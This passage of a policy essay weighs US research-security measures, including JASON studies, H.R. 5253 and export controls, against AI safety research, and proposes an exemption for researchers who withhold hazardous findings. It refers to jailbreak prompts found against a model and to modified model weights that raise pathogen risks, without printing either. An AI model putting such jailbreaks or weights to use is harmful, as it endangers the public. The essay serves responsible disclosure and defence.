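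The harm from restriction is just as poorly measured. JASON's 2019 study reports that the number of foreign full-time graduate students in computer science at American universities rose from 7,883 in 1995 to 45,970 in 2015, while the number of American students rose only from 8,627 to 12,539. By 2015 foreign students made up nearly four-fifths of the total, so the field would shrink badly if many of them went elsewhere. But these figures don't measure how many would leave because of new controls.

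Most of the other evidence for this harm consists of predictions. In 2018, when the Commerce Department was considering export controls on AI, Stanford's director of export compliance warned in Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* that accepting controlled work could deter top foreign students. The loss at the Notre Dame laboratory, which turned away applicants from the Middle East, is documented, but it is only one case.

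Both sides also have interests to protect. University associations represent institutions that want grants and foreign students, JASON wrote for an agency that funds open research, and the select committee has built its reputation on exposing ties with China.

On this evidence, restrictions on particular partners are easier to justify than restrictions on whole fields. American universities would lose little by giving up joint projects with a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory, whose purpose nobody disputes. Controls on AI research as a field would affect almost every computer science department in the country, and their benefit has not been measured.

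### Dangerous in anyone's hands

Suppose the group behind finding B has no Chinese partner and no Pentagon grant, and posts its modified weights on a public website. The group would pass every check in the measures above, yet both the Chinese military and a lone attacker in the United States could download the weights.

The same measures could hinder a more careful group. If it withheld the weights and worked with a virologist at a listed Chinese university to improve screening of DNA orders, H.R. 5253 would bar it from using federal money for the project. The bill would not stop the group from posting the weights.

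The argument about know-how is also weaker for AI safety than for lasers or explosives. Finding A's prompts contain everything an attacker needs, so a leak does as much damage as a year of collaboration. The argument does apply to the skill of finding new jailbreaks, which a visitor could learn from the group and take home to a military laboratory. The professor should consider this risk before accepting a visitor from such a laboratory, even though the law allows the visit.

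Classification handles hazardous findings no better, because the government normally can't classify what a research group discovers on its own. If classification is the only restriction allowed, the professor decides whether to publish such findings, and may be careful or reckless.

JASON's 2024 test comes closest to addressing the problem, because it is based on what could happen if information got out. Its possible controls include approval before researchers post data or software, which might have caught finding B's weights. But the NSF would apply the test to proposals, before expert review. Grants typically run for three to five years, so the test could miss hazards that emerge in the middle of a project, as finding A did. JASON also acknowledges that the NSF doesn't yet have the security expertise to apply the test across all its relevant programmes.

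### A lawful middle route

Neither JASON nor the House committees recommend a special legal route for researchers who withhold results to protect the public. The nearest precedent is in the export controls on hacking tools, which exempt vulnerability disclosure. The Commerce Department could write a similar exemption for hazardous research findings, in two parts.

One part would be a protected period for disclosure. If a group recorded at the start its reasons for withholding materials and a publication date, the materials would still count as intended for publication for up to, say, 180 days. Finding A's prompts would clearly stay outside export controls while the developer worked on a patch, and the group's lawyer would no longer have to rely on what the Bureau of Industry and Security meant by deleting two words from a draft. The protected period would not cover finding B's weights, because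 the group never intends to publish them.

The other part would allow licence-free sharing with vetted researchers, such as the one in Zurich, who need the materials to check a result or build a defence. Recipients would agree not to pass them on. The exemption would exclude embargoed countries and institutions on the Entity List, and the university would keep a record of recipients for the Commerce Department to inspect.

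The select committee would probably call this a new loophole, because a professor could label ordinary technology hazardous and send it to a partner in China. The committee could also point out that the government's lists omit many defence-linked institutions. The university should therefore vet recipients itself, and the exemption should not cover joint development. Universities might object that an official definition of "hazardous" would give agencies another vague label to apply too broadly. Letting only the researchers invoke the exemption would address much of that concern, although a funding agency could still press them to use it.

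The exemption would have only a modest practical benefit, because most withheld AI materials probably need no licence for most recipients anyway. It would mainly save professors from having to confirm this file by file. Even so, researchers who are trying to be careful should not face more legal work than those who publish everything.

The exclusion should not cover finding B's questions about listed pathogens. Export controls on that information exist to keep it from people who might make biological weapons, and a government has good reason to check each foreign recipient itself.
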